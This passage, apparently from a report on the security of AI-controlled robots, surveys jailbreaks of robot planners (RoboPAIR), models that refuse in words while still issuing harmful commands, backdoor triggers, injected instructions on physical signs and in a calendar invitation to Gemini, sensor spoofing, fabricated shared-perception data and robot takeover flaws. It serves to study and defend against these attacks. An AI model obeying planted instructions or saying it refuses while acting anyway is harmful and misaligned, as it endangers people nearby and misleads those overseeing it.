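4. The model calls a ready-made skill for each step, or outputs the movements directly.
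5. A motor controller works out how far each joint must turn and adjusts the motors many times a second.
6. The arm moves, which changes the scene in front of the cameras, and the robot goes back to the second stage.

In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind around real robot arms. Its language model, GPT-4-turbo, received a spoken order as text, then wrote a reply for the person and a list of commands for the arm. Other software read the reply aloud and carried out the commands.

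The motor controller has no information about the purpose of a movement. It will move a pan of boiling water towards a child as precisely as towards a sink. Any check for harm has to happen in the earlier stages, or in separate software that screens commands before they reach the motors.

### Fixed skills and direct movements

The model's output determines what such software can check. With fixed skills, engineers write the code for opening a door or gripping an object, and the model only chooses the skill and the object. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in the camera image and the instruction and outputs the movements itself. In a common design, each output is a few numbers that specify how far to move and rotate the gripper and whether to close it.

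| | Language model with fixed skills | VLA model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A named skill and its target, such as "open" and "dishwasher door" | Small movements, several times a second |
| What software can check beforehand | Whether the task allows this skill, on this object, at this point | Whether the next movements stay in a permitted space and avoid known obstacles |
| What is hard to check | What a series of permitted skills adds up to | What the movements are for |
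| Main limitation | The robot can't do anything for which nobody wrote a skill | The robot has no readable plan, unless the model also writes one |

A VLA model may be able to free a stuck clip that no engineer anticipated. But if it reaches for the knife block instead of the dishwasher, the first few numbers it outputs look like those for any other reach to the left. Limits on speed and force work with either design because they don't depend on the movement's purpose.

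### Talking a planner into harm

A planner's language model usually refuses an openly harmful order, and a jailbreak is wording that gets past the refusal. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboPAIR, a program that automates the search for such wording. One language model writes a request and the robot's model answers it. Two more models score the answer, one for how harmful it is and the other for whether the robot could run it. The first model then uses both scores to revise the request. An earlier program for attacking chatbots didn't check whether the robot could run the answer, and it often produced harmful explanations or commands that the robot didn't have.

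The researchers tested three systems on seven harmful tasks each, such as colliding with a person or driving into a closed construction zone. They ran five trials per task.

| System | What counted as success | Direct request | Repeated request with fewer details | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, NVIDIA's driving model | A dangerous written plan for a video clip | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
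| Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | Actions that achieved the task, including searching and reporting | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog that uses GPT-3.5 | The physical action the researchers had asked for | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The Dolphins trials involved no vehicle, while the robot dog physically moved. The perfect scores are less certain than they look, because repeated trials of the same task tend to have similar results. All five direct requests that worked on Dolphins were for the same task, ignoring a stop sign. The language models are also old, so the table is a poor guide to how often a robot sold in 2026 would comply.

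The finding that the attack hardly needed RoboPAIR has aged better. After a refusal, the researchers asked again with fewer details about the situation, and the three systems complied in 101 of 105 trials. Robey and colleagues explain that harm in robotics depends on context. Walking forward down a corridor is harmless unless somebody is standing there, so a model can't recognise a harmful order from its wording alone.

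Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness, in which a model might refuse to hurt a person but accept an order describing only the physical step that would cause the injury. In software tests on GPT-4-turbo, rephrasing harmful requests this way raised their success rate from 25% to 65%.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks on such robots, lists heavy computation and the need for extensive access to the model as limitations of methods like RoboPAIR. These limitations do little to protect robots if simply repeating a request works nearly as well.

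An attacker needs some way to give the robot orders. Zhang and colleagues' robot arms and the robot dog both took spoken commands, so anyone within earshot of a similar repair robot could try to jailbreak it. If the robot accepts only signed orders from the firm's agent, a visitor in the kitchen can't jailbreak it by talking to it, but an attacker who has taken over that agent can still do so through the agent's orders.

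### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A robot may carry out a harmful action even when the model controlling it refuses. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model sometimes wrote that it couldn't help but still included the harmful action in its list of commands. The control software carried out the commands without using the written reply.

The researchers attribute this partly to safety training, which covers ordinary language more thoroughly than the code-like text in which models write commands. A model can therefore learn to refuse a harmful request in words without learning to omit the command. Adding an instruction about output format made this mismatch more common.

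They measured this with a set of 277 harmful requests. With the added instruction, GPT-4-turbo produced the harmful action in 66% of cases, compared with 25% for direct requests. The rates for the newer GPT-4o were lower, at 54% and 24%, but adding the instruction was still the most successful of the three methods they tried on it.

After those software tests, the researchers ran 35 trials of each method on real arms from Universal Robots and Elephant Robotics. The arms carried out the harmful command in 68.57% of trials on average, against 22.85% for direct requests. That average combines the mismatch with the other two methods (a role-play jailbreak and the harmless-sounding descriptions), so it doesn't show how often an arm acted against its own spoken refusal.

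A safety test that checks only a model's replies would count every such case as a success for the safety training. The householder could be misled in the same way if her assistant received the robot's replies but not its commands. The assistant would have a message refusing to leave the door open, but no sign that the robot then left it open.

### Hidden triggers

A jailbreak happens while the robot is in use, but an attacker can also plant a contextual backdoor months earlier. The attacker adds examples to the model's training data, or to the worked examples that developers put in its instructions. From these examples, the model learns to respond to a certain cue with a harmful action, while the robot behaves normally when the cue is absent.

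Wang and colleagues cite a self-driving vehicle that accelerates towards obstacles when a particular object stands by the road. They suggest that rain could also be a trigger. With rain as the trigger, nobody has to be near the vehicle or send it a message, and every vehicle with the same model may fail in the same rainstorm.

Ordinary testing is bad at finding such triggers. Suppose the cue appears in one of every 10,000 scenes. The chance that none of 1,000 random test scenes contains it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 10,000 scenes, the chance is still about 37%. Testers can do better by deliberately varying weather, objects and lighting, but they have to guess which cue the attacker chose.

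An attacker could plant a backdoor in a repair robot through a batch of worked examples that its maker bought from another company. If the robot uses fixed skills, an engineer reading the examples might notice one that ends with an unexplained command to unlock a door. Examples for a VLA model pair images with long lists of numbers, so a harmful movement is much harder to notice. Wang and colleagues describe how backdoors work but give no success rates, so there is less evidence here than for jailbreaks.

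### Signs that give orders

A model that can read will also read any text in front of the camera, so an attacker can inject instructions without sending the robot a message or accessing its software. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, on images of signs carrying false instructions. They used a computer search to find wording and an appearance that worked across many images of a scene, then tried the signs on new images. The table gives the share of images on which the model chose the attacker's answer.

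| Task | Test material | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof for an emergency landing | Digital images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Car chooses its next action | Digital images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone looks for a particular police car | Digital images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car faces an obstacle that carries the sign | Photographs of a printed sign | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
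| Robotic car faces an obstacle with the sign to one side | Photographs of a printed sign | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Only the last two rows involve a real machine, a robotic car blocked by another robotic car. The safe decision was to stop. Burbano and colleagues photographed the scene from the car's viewpoint in varied lighting and positions, and counted how often the model told the car to proceed. The percentages therefore measure the model's decisions about photographs rather than how often the cars collided.

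Even without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer for a third of the driving images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made few such mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often. The researchers attribute this to its better text recognition, which suggests that a model can become easier to hijack as it gets better at reading.

In one case on the robotic car, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and mentioned the risk of a collision. But it then took the paper sign in front of the obstacle as evidence that moving forward was safe.

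Robots need to read some of the writing around them, so they can't prevent this by ignoring all of it. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the problem trust boundary confusion. The householder's dishwasher might carry a label warning the robot to disconnect the power before opening the panel, while a fraudster might have left a note on the counter asking it to unlock the back door. The model receives both as pixels, with nothing to establish who wrote them. The robot risks causing a short circuit if it ignores both and letting in a burglar if it obeys both.

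Chang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For household tasks, they used 100 combinations of a user's order and a conflicting sign, and the models planned with actions such as grab, place and open. The models could read the signs well but often used them in fewer than 10% of decisions. Models with better spatial perception used the signs more, but followed misleading ones more readily than helpful ones.

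These low rates are consistent with the high ones in *CHAI* because the tests differed. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the sign competed with an explicit order from the user, and the basic version was plain text laid over the image. Burbano and colleagues refined their signs for the attack and asked the driving model only what the vehicle should do next. The scoring also differed. Chang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it shifted the plan more towards the sign's goal than the user's, which can happen without the robot completing anything harmful.

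All these experiments used models that write plans or choose among named actions, so their success rates don't carry over to VLA models, which need separate tests. A VLA model takes in the same camera images, so signs and hidden triggers can reach it too. It may have learned from recorded movements but never learned to refuse an order. A mismatch between words and actions can arise only if the model also produces words.

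### The invitation that opened a window

An attacker can make a machine move even if the machine has no camera or language model of its own. The calendar attack on Google's Gemini assistant in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, mentioned earlier, worked through ordinary smart-home devices. Nassi, Cohen and Yair put instructions in an invitation's title to open windows and switch on a boiler and lights. They attacked only their own accounts.

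Gemini consists of an orchestrator and specialist agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. Google had designed it so that the calendar agent couldn't start the home agent, but the orchestrator could start any agent. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent passed the invitation's title to the orchestrator. The title contained planted instructions to wait for an ordinary remark later in the conversation, such as the user thanking the assistant, before sending the command to the window. A guard that checked only while the assistant was reading the calendar would have missed that command.

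The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted invitations from him. The researchers recorded their 14 attacks on video. The recordings show that the attacks worked on a product in public use, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

The researchers informed Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare fixes. In a statement that June, Google listed three defences: more frequent requests for users to confirm sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google said it had tested these defences internally and released them to all users before the paper appeared.

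Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical before any fixes, although their own list puts ten of the 14 in that range, which is 71%. They calculated that a set of defences they recommend would leave no threat above medium. They rescored the threats without repeating the attacks, and the result depends on a narrow margin. They score the likelihood of an attack from 0 to 3 on six factors and take the average. With the defences in place, the six scores are 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, for an average of 1.17, just under the 1.2 threshold below which an attack counts as unlikely. If one factor were a point higher, for example because attackers needed less time to prepare, the average would be 1.33 and opening the windows would again be a high risk.

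One of the recommended defences runs each request twice, with and without the outside data. If the assistant would open the window only in the run that includes the invitation, it asks the user first. This defence needs no list of known attacks, but it roughly doubles the work. It would also interrupt the user whenever outside data gave a good reason to act, such as a message that guests will arrive early and the heating should go on.

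### What the defences stop and what they cost

For robots, Zhang and colleagues tested software that compares the meaning of a model's reply with the meaning of its commands. They also tried training the model on experience from a simulated environment to help it better predict the results of its actions. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023.

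| Method of attack | No defence | Comparing words and commands | Training on simulated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 24% | 17% | 23% |
| Role-play jailbreak | 40% | 34% | 46% |
| Refusal in words, action in commands | 36% | 21% | 38% |
| Harmless-sounding description | 60% | 58% | 49% |

The researchers report that the comparison cut success by 22.27% on average. This figure averages proportional reductions, and the average fall in percentage points was 7.5. The comparison helped most against the mismatch it was meant to detect. It did almost nothing against harmless-sounding descriptions, because when a model agrees to an order and then carries it out, there is no mismatch to detect.

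The table covers only harmful requests, so it can't show how many harmless ones the comparison would block. A stricter rule would send nothing to the motors whenever the reply contains a refusal. That would stop the arm from carrying out a request that the reply refuses, but it would also stop the arm from acting on a sensible reply such as "I can't remove the pump yet, so I'll turn off the water first."

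Training on simulated experience made attacks that use harmless-sounding descriptions less successful, but it made two of the other attacks more effective. Developers who train a model against one attack therefore need to retest it against the others. Wang and colleagues recommend adversarial training, which for backdoors means training the model on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with the correct outputs. Developers must first find or guess the trigger, and they need to retest the model against other attacks after this training too.

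A robot can also simulate a plan before running it. If the simulated arm hits a cupboard while pulling out the rack, the software rejects the plan. This catches physical accidents that aren't apparent from the words alone. It is less useful against misuse, because a robot can film every room for a burglar without hitting anything. The simulation also contains only what the sensors have recorded, so it won't include a child who walks in a minute later.

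False alarms add up over a long job, just as agents' errors do. If the simulator wrongly rejects 2% of safe steps, each independently, only about 55% of harmless 30-step repairs will finish without an interruption. The firm would need somebody on call to deal with the others.

Limiting the robot's skills avoids relying on a model's judgement, but the limits have to cover combinations of skills. The Unitree robot dog had 24 functions, and Robey and colleagues could use them to carry out every harmful task they tested. Secret surveillance, for example, needed only walking, crouching, taking a photograph and describing it. One function switched off obstacle avoidance. No customer's request should be able to trigger a function like that, and removing it from the model's list has little downside.

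The camera is harder to restrict, because a repair robot can't work without one. Fixed software could allow photographs only within a metre of the dishwasher and keep them from leaving the robot. But the robot then couldn't photograph a leak under the sink, and the firm would have to ask the householder for wider permission. That loss of usefulness is easy to predict but will vary from job to job.

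Chang and colleagues report that six existing defences against misleading signs made models ignore too many helpful ones. Their own defence uses separate agents to read the scene and make the decision, and these agents assess whether a sign is reliable before it can affect the plan. They report that it preserved more than 95% of helpful signs, cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%, and carried over from simulation to a physical system.

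A loss of just under 5% may still be too much where signs prevent injuries, because a robot that passes 20 genuine warnings a day would miss almost one a day. The defence also includes randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to copies of an image and uses the most common result. This can guarantee that small changes to the pixels won't alter the decision, but the guarantee doesn't cover a change as big as adding a large, legible sign.

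For the most serious actions, the firm could give the robot in the householder's kitchen a simpler rule: a sign may stop the robot or make it wait, but may never start a movement. The robot would obey the warning about the power and ignore the note about the back door. The same rule would have prevented the robotic car from obeying the signs telling it to proceed. A prankster could still halt the repair with a false warning, and the robot would have to call the firm when a genuine sign told it to do something new.

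## False sensor readings and shared perception

A rule about signs protects the householder only if the robot's camera and other sensors record the kitchen correctly. An attacker who interferes with a sensor can falsify its readings before any model or safety software receives them.

### From a physical signal to a number

A gyroscope measures how fast a drone or robot is turning. Inside the chip, a tiny weight vibrates, and turning the chip pushes the weight sideways. Electronics convert this movement into an electrical signal, filter it and measure it many times a second. Each measurement is sent as a number along a data line to the controller. On a drone, driver software then reads and smooths the numbers, the main program works out the drone's tilt, and the motor controller adjusts the rotors (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, *Un-Rocking Drones*, 2023).

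The controller receives only the sensor's reading, so if that reading is "turning left at 20 degrees a second", it can't distinguish a real turn from a loud sound shaking the weight inside the sensor. Smoothing the readings doesn't always help, because a vibration too fast for the sensor's measuring rate can look like a slow, real movement. Wagon wheels in films can seem to turn slowly backwards for the same reason.

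| Interference | What it alters | What the controller may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The vibrating weight in a motion sensor | A turn that never happened |
| Radio waves | The data line between sensor and controller | Corrupted numbers from every sensor on the line |
| Light | The image inside the camera | A blinded view, or an obstacle at a false distance |
| False satellite signal | The radio signal at the receiver | A false position |
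| Material that absorbs or redirects radar | The echo on its way back to the radar | A missing object, or one that isn't there |

### Tests on drones, cameras and radar

Small structures vibrate most strongly at a particular pitch, as a wine glass does. In 2015, Son, Shin and colleagues played sounds at 15 models of gyroscope and disturbed seven of them (*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*). The true number could be higher than seven, because for five of the other eight, the manufacturers' data sheets list a resonant pitch that the tests didn't find. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that such noise can disrupt 15 commercial gyroscopes, but that is the number tested.

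Son and colleagues then built two drones, each with a vulnerable gyroscope, and attached a small speaker to each. One drone, whose software used the gyroscope's readings without checking them, lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The other kept flying because the sound affected only the measurement of its heading, which its compass also measured.

Radio interference can defeat that kind of backup. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) targeted the data line instead of the sensors. The controller's circuit board acted as an unintended antenna, and the interference corrupted readings from the gyroscope, accelerometer, compass and air-pressure sensor together. In a test on a real drone hovering while attached to a frame, the rotors slowed or stopped and the drone flipped. In a simulation, a drone crashed from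 a height of 5.6 metres within about a second.

According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, *Remote Attacks on Drones Vision Sensors* (Fu, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) found that focused laser pulses could blind drones' cameras, so that the drones failed to avoid obstacles or track targets. The survey gives no success rate.

Light can also create a false obstacle. A stereo camera has two lenses, and software calculates the distance Z to an object from how far its position differs between the two images:

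Z = f × b / d

The software calculates an object's distance as fb/d, where f is the focal length, b is the distance between the lenses and d is the difference in the object's position between the two images. DoubleStar, developed by Zhou, Yan and colleagues, projects light so that the software matches bright spots in the two images as if they were one object. If the false spots differ in position by twice as much as a real obstacle would, the software places the object at half the distance. The camera records a misleading sign correctly, but the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. *FlyTrap*, by Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2026), likewise exploits a drone's tracking system to draw it dangerously close to its target.

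A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with false ones. The ordinary civilian GPS signal carries no signature that would expose the forgery. A sudden jump in position is fairly easy to detect because it conflicts with the motion sensors' readings, but a slow drift is harder to notice. Jang and colleagues point out that false signals also mislead other receivers in the area.

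Radar detects objects by their echoes, so an attacker can fool it by changing the object or its surroundings, without tampering with the radar. In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) made tags that absorb, reflect or filter radar waves. The tags need no power and, by their estimate, cost about $10. A tag hid a rock from a test radar on a car in 88% of attempts and an intruder from a radar on a light pole in 93%. A tag hanging from a small drone produced a false obstacle in 95% of attempts. The experiments used test sensors rather than commercial driving or alarm systems, and when the radar moved towards its target, it moved at a slow walking pace.

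### Why extra sensors may not help

Suppose the repair robot has three sensors measuring the distance to a glass door, and they read 4.0, 4.1 and 12.0 metres. The mean is

(4.0 + 4.1 + 12.0) / 3 = 6.7

so a robot that relied on the mean would expect about 2.6 metres more space than it has. The median, or middle value, is 4.1. However far the attacker changes the one false reading, the median stays between the lowest and highest of the three, and close to the two honest readings.

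The median fails when two of the three sensors share a fault. If the readings are 4.0, 12.0 and 12.1 metres, the median is 12.0 and the robot may drive into the door. In general, 2f + 1 readings can tolerate f false ones, so tolerating two takes five sensors.

Adding sensors helps only if the same interference can't affect most of them. Three identical gyroscopes may all respond to the same sound. The compass on the surviving drone was more useful than another gyroscope would have been because it measured the heading differently. But different sensors can still share a weakness, as the attack on the data line showed. Adding radars may not help either. Chen and colleagues argue that their tags work across a wide range of radar signals, and a follow-up called *mmVanish* extends the disappearing-object attack to several radars.

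Shielding can reduce the interference that reaches a sensor. When Son and colleagues put simple barriers between a speaker and a gyroscope, the sound's effect fell to between 16% and 60% of its original strength, depending on the direction of movement. But enclosing electronics can make them overheat. Metal shielding against radio waves also adds cost and can block a drone's own communications and disturb its compass.

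The robot could instead act on the most cautious reading. In both examples above, it would assume the door is 4.0 metres away. An attacker could then stop the robot by faking a single nearby obstacle, but in a kitchen that usually just delays the repair. On a motorway, the same rule could cause an accident, because a car that brakes hard for a false obstacle may be hit from behind. Designers therefore have to decide, for each machine, whether it is worse to stop for a false obstacle or to ignore a real one.

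Even a check that correctly detects an attack can do so too late. In Jang and colleagues' test, the rotor commands went wrong within 0.025 seconds. They calculate that one existing recovery method, which replaces a corrupted sensor with a software estimate, would take 0.575 seconds to detect the attack. The method would also need a working accelerometer, but the interference had corrupted that sensor too.

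### Objects that only a peer reports

Vehicles and robots can also receive false readings from each other. Suppose a self-driving van is bringing the repair robot to the householder, and a parked lorry hides a side street from the van's sensors. A car beyond the lorry can see into the street and shares its view with the van, which is called collaborative perception.

The car can share its view as raw measurements from its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), as intermediate results from its neural network, or as a finished list of objects. The list is the easiest to falsify, because an attacker only has to add, move or delete an entry.

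Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, falsified the raw measurements and the intermediate results. Their attacks could add a nonexistent car or erase a real one. To make an added car plausible in the raw data, software calculated which laser pulses would have hit it, allowing for objects that blocked the view. In simulated traffic, every type of attack succeeded more than 86% of the time. They also tested the attacks on three real vehicles running Baidu's Apollo driving software, and report that the attacks triggered hazards such as hard braking and collisions.

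The attacker in this study controlled a genuine participating car and altered the data before the car's software put it into a protected message, so a signature on the message would still have been valid. An honest car can also sign a false report. If a tag hides a pedestrian from the car's radar, the car may tell the van that the street is empty. Secure hardware could make a car's software harder to tamper with, but it couldn't correct a reading that was already false when it reached the software.

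### Checking one view against another

One way to catch false readings is to check whether the cars' reports are geometrically consistent. In the system the 2023 team proposed, each car divides the area around it into free, occupied and unknown space, and shares the resulting map. If one car marks part of the side street as occupied and another marks it as free, at least one of them is wrong. The system then compares the combined map with the list of detected objects. A reported car shouldn't stand on free ground, and every moving thing on the road should appear in the list. These checks detected 91.5% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

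Another check is whether the reported motion is physically possible. If one report places a car 20 metres away and the next, a tenth of a second later, places it two metres away, the car would have had to travel at 180 metres a second. Software can reject such a jump without knowing who sent the reports. A patient attacker can get round this check by making an invented car approach at a normal speed.

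Newer tests suggest that small falsifications are harder to catch than large ones. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), two of whom were on the 2023 team, slightly shifted the reported position of a real car that the victim could also see. Shifting a four-metre car half a metre sideways puts it on only 4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres of ground that others have marked as free, and the 2023 check raises an alarm only above about 2.7 square metres.

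Such small errors matter because the van's software predicts where other cars are going. Suppose false reports move a car sideways by 10 centimetres in each of five updates, a tenth of a second apart. The car's reported position is wrong by only half a metre, but the software calculates that the car is moving sideways at one metre a second. It then predicts that the car will be another three metres over in three seconds. If that would put the car in the van's lane, the van brakes.

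In simulations where the victim reacted to the false data, this kind of attack caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. The opposite attack, which made an approaching car seem to move away, increased the risk of a collision in 40% of scenarios. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. The researchers' defence closely checks the objects that affect the victim's next manoeuvre, and detected 58% to 84% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate.

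These figures come from simulations and recorded road data, not from moving cars. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could inspect a perception model, normally the copy in his own car. That assumption is realistic if all the cars use the same model, but if they use different ones, an attack developed on his model must also work on the victim's.

### When only one peer has a view

All checks based on overlapping views need an honest peer that can see the place in question. If only one car can see into the side street, the van has nothing to compare that car's report with. Two matching reports don't help either if one attacker sent both under different identities.

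The van can still limit how much it relies on the report. It can treat the side street as unknown instead of free, and drive slowly enough to stop within the distance its own sensors can see. If it travels at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes at rate a, it needs a stopping distance of

v × t + v² / (2a)

A vehicle's stopping distance is about 33 metres at 50 km/h and 15 metres at 30 km/h, assuming a reaction time of one second and braking of 5 metres per second squared. A van with 16 metres of clear view should slow to about 30 km/h, even if a nearby car reports that the street is empty.

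This gives up part of the benefit of sharing, since the van could otherwise have driven faster. The van can still slow down further if the car sends a warning. A false warning would then delay the van, but gentle braking is less likely than an emergency stop to cause an accident behind it.

Attacks on hidden areas may also be less dangerous than they seem. Zhang and colleagues argue in the 2026 study that objects hidden from the victim tend to be far away. In their example from earlier work, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres away. But on a residential street, a child behind a parked lorry can be both hidden and close.

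### How practical these attacks are

Distance seriously limits attacks with sound and radio waves. Son and colleagues placed their speaker about ten centimetres from the gyroscope. They calculated that the same speaker would work from about 17 centimetres away, and that much more powerful equipment could reach about 38 metres, but they didn't test either range in flight. Jang and colleagues attacked their hovering drone from at most 2.4 metres. The power required grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an attack from 24 metres would need about 100 times as much power.

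Results on home-built drones also don't transfer directly to commercial ones. Attacking two control boards used in more advanced drones took about 47 and 98 times as much power as attacking the simple boards in the same study. *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, a web page about these experiments, explains that testing whole drones was difficult because radio regulations required the team to work in a shielded chamber, which blocked GPS. One type of drone couldn't hover without GPS, and another needed at least 15 metres of height. The team left long-range field tests to future work.

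Radar tags are cheap, but an attacker has to design and position them well. Fewer than 5% of attempts to falsify distance or direction worked when Chen and colleagues placed tags by their own judgement, compared with more than 99% when they used a simulator to choose the design and position. An attacker who can't predict where a vehicle will be has a harder task than a team that prepares the scene.

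An attacker who shares false data doesn't need to be close to the victim's sensors or own special transmitters. But he needs to control a participating vehicle, and his software has to produce convincing data within a fraction of a second. He may also have few potential victims, since the 2023 study describes road trials of the technology in countries including Germany, France, Japan and the United States, not widespread use.

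Interfering with motion sensors works better for making a machine fail than for making it do a particular job. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to bring down a drone, but a burglar who wants the robot to unlock the back door gains little by making it fall over. A false message to the firm's agent would suit him better, because it needs no special equipment and can be sent from anywhere.

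False satellite signals are the clearest case of an attack used regularly outside tests, and pilots often report them near war zones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of attacks with sound, radar tags or falsified shared perception. The experiments show that these attacks are possible, but not whether criminals use them. The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but investigators could easily mistake one for an ordinary sensor fault.

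## Device takeovers and the physical limits that contain them

An attacker who logs in to a robot's computer can command the motors himself, whatever the repair firm's agent has ordered. He doesn't need to falsify the robot's sensor readings or manipulate its model. He usually wants root access, which is full control of the operating system. With it he can read every file, run any program and switch off the software that prevents collisions.

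### Ways in that bypass the model

Household robots rarely have a keyboard, so the owner connects a new one to her Wi-Fi by sending the password from her phone over Bluetooth. The robot has to distinguish her phone from a stranger's. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found that the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, recognized its owner's phone by a single encryption key shared by every unit and the phone app. The robot sent no nonce (a number used only once) and had no secret of its own, so a stranger who took the app apart to find the key could pass as the owner from within Bluetooth range and link the robot to his own account. He could also decrypt a recorded setup and learn the household's Wi-Fi password.

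Many devices stay connected to their maker's servers so that owners can control them when they are out. They often use MQTT, a protocol in which devices send messages to a central server called the broker. Each message is labeled with a topic, and programs receive the messages for the topics they subscribe to. The broker should check that a user has logged in and which devices that user owns. If it checks only the login, any customer can receive every other customer's messages.

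A maker should also sign its software updates so that its robots can reject altered ones. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a flaw that would let an attacker alter an update that Unitree's robots would still accept. In February 2026, the flaw seemed to affect all of Unitree's products, but nobody had published a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

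Inside a robot, separate programs for vision, balance and movement exchange messages through shared software called middleware. Designers often assume that only the robot's own programs can reach it, so a program may act on any message in the right format. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot had a bridge that carried messages from the network around it into the middleware without checking who sent them. Together with two other faults, the bridge let anyone on that network run programs as root.

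### One key for a whole fleet

Suppose an attacker needs a day to extract the key from one robot. If 10,000 robots each have their own key, he needs more than 27 years to get them all. If they share a key, he needs only one day, and the maker can't shut him out without changing the key in every robot.

The table lists four cases from September 2025 onwards in which one discovery exposed many machines.

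| Machines | Number exposed | What researchers could do | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1, September 2025 | Every unit on the firmware of the time | Run any command as root from Bluetooth range | Still missing on 7 October 2025 |
| DJI Romo vacuums, February 2026 | About 7,000 | Watch, listen and read floor plans over the internet | Server patches on 8 and 10 February |
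| Yarbo garden robots, May 2026 | About 11,000 | Drive them and use their cameras over the internet | Patches followed the disclosure |
| Unitree G1 EDU, August 2026 | Units on firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 | Run any command as root, and spread from one robot to another | Server fixed in July, no confirmed firmware fix |

Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov developed UniPwn, the 2025 attack on Unitree robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that a stranger could pass the Bluetooth check with the shared key and then send a command in place of a Wi-Fi name or password. The robot ran the command as root. The published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris pointed out that an attacker could install spyware and block later updates.

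The researchers contacted Unitree in May. The company replied in July that a fix might take years, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a group of security researchers. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed this flaw.

Good encryption elsewhere in a robot doesn't make up for a key shared by every unit. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, yet its shared keys led to root access. They also found that the G1 sent sensor data to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator, which is a privacy problem even if nobody breaks in.

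In 2026, Olivier Laflamme examined newer G1 firmware, in which each robot had its own key. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, describes how the robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of that key, which only Unitree's servers could decrypt. The servers decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. An attacker within range could get a robot's key with one request, so individual keys gave little more protection than a shared one. Laflamme then used further faults to move the robot onto his own Wi-Fi network and gain root access.

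He also made one hijacked robot attack another. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), in the Russian magazine Хакер, reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots but tested the spread on only two, in the same room. A lone robot in the householder's kitchen would have no others to infect, but the danger would be greater at the repair firm's depot if its robots charge side by side overnight.

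Unitree added the missing ownership check in July and paid Laflamme $5,000. An attacker now needs either a key obtained earlier or access to the owner's account. The faults in the robot itself take longer to fix, and The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware release that fixes them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

IEEE Spectrum reports that researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots because they are affordable and easy to get, so flaws in more expensive robots may have had less scrutiny. These cases therefore don't show that Unitree's robots are worse than all others. But *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) finds that security varies sharply between makers. It also points out that Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs share firmware and cloud services, so a flaw in one product can affect the others.

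### Vacuums and mowers controlled from far away

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum's app communicated with DJI's servers, then connected using his own device's token. DroneXL (2026) explains that DJI's message broker accepted the valid token and let him subscribe to messages from every Romo. In nine minutes he collected over 100,000 messages from vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, listen through microphones and see floor plans of strangers' homes.

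DJI replied that its connections had always used TLS encryption. TLS protected the messages on their way to the broker, but the broker sent them to the wrong customer. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Azdoufal told the news site The Verge about the flaw and did not exploit it.

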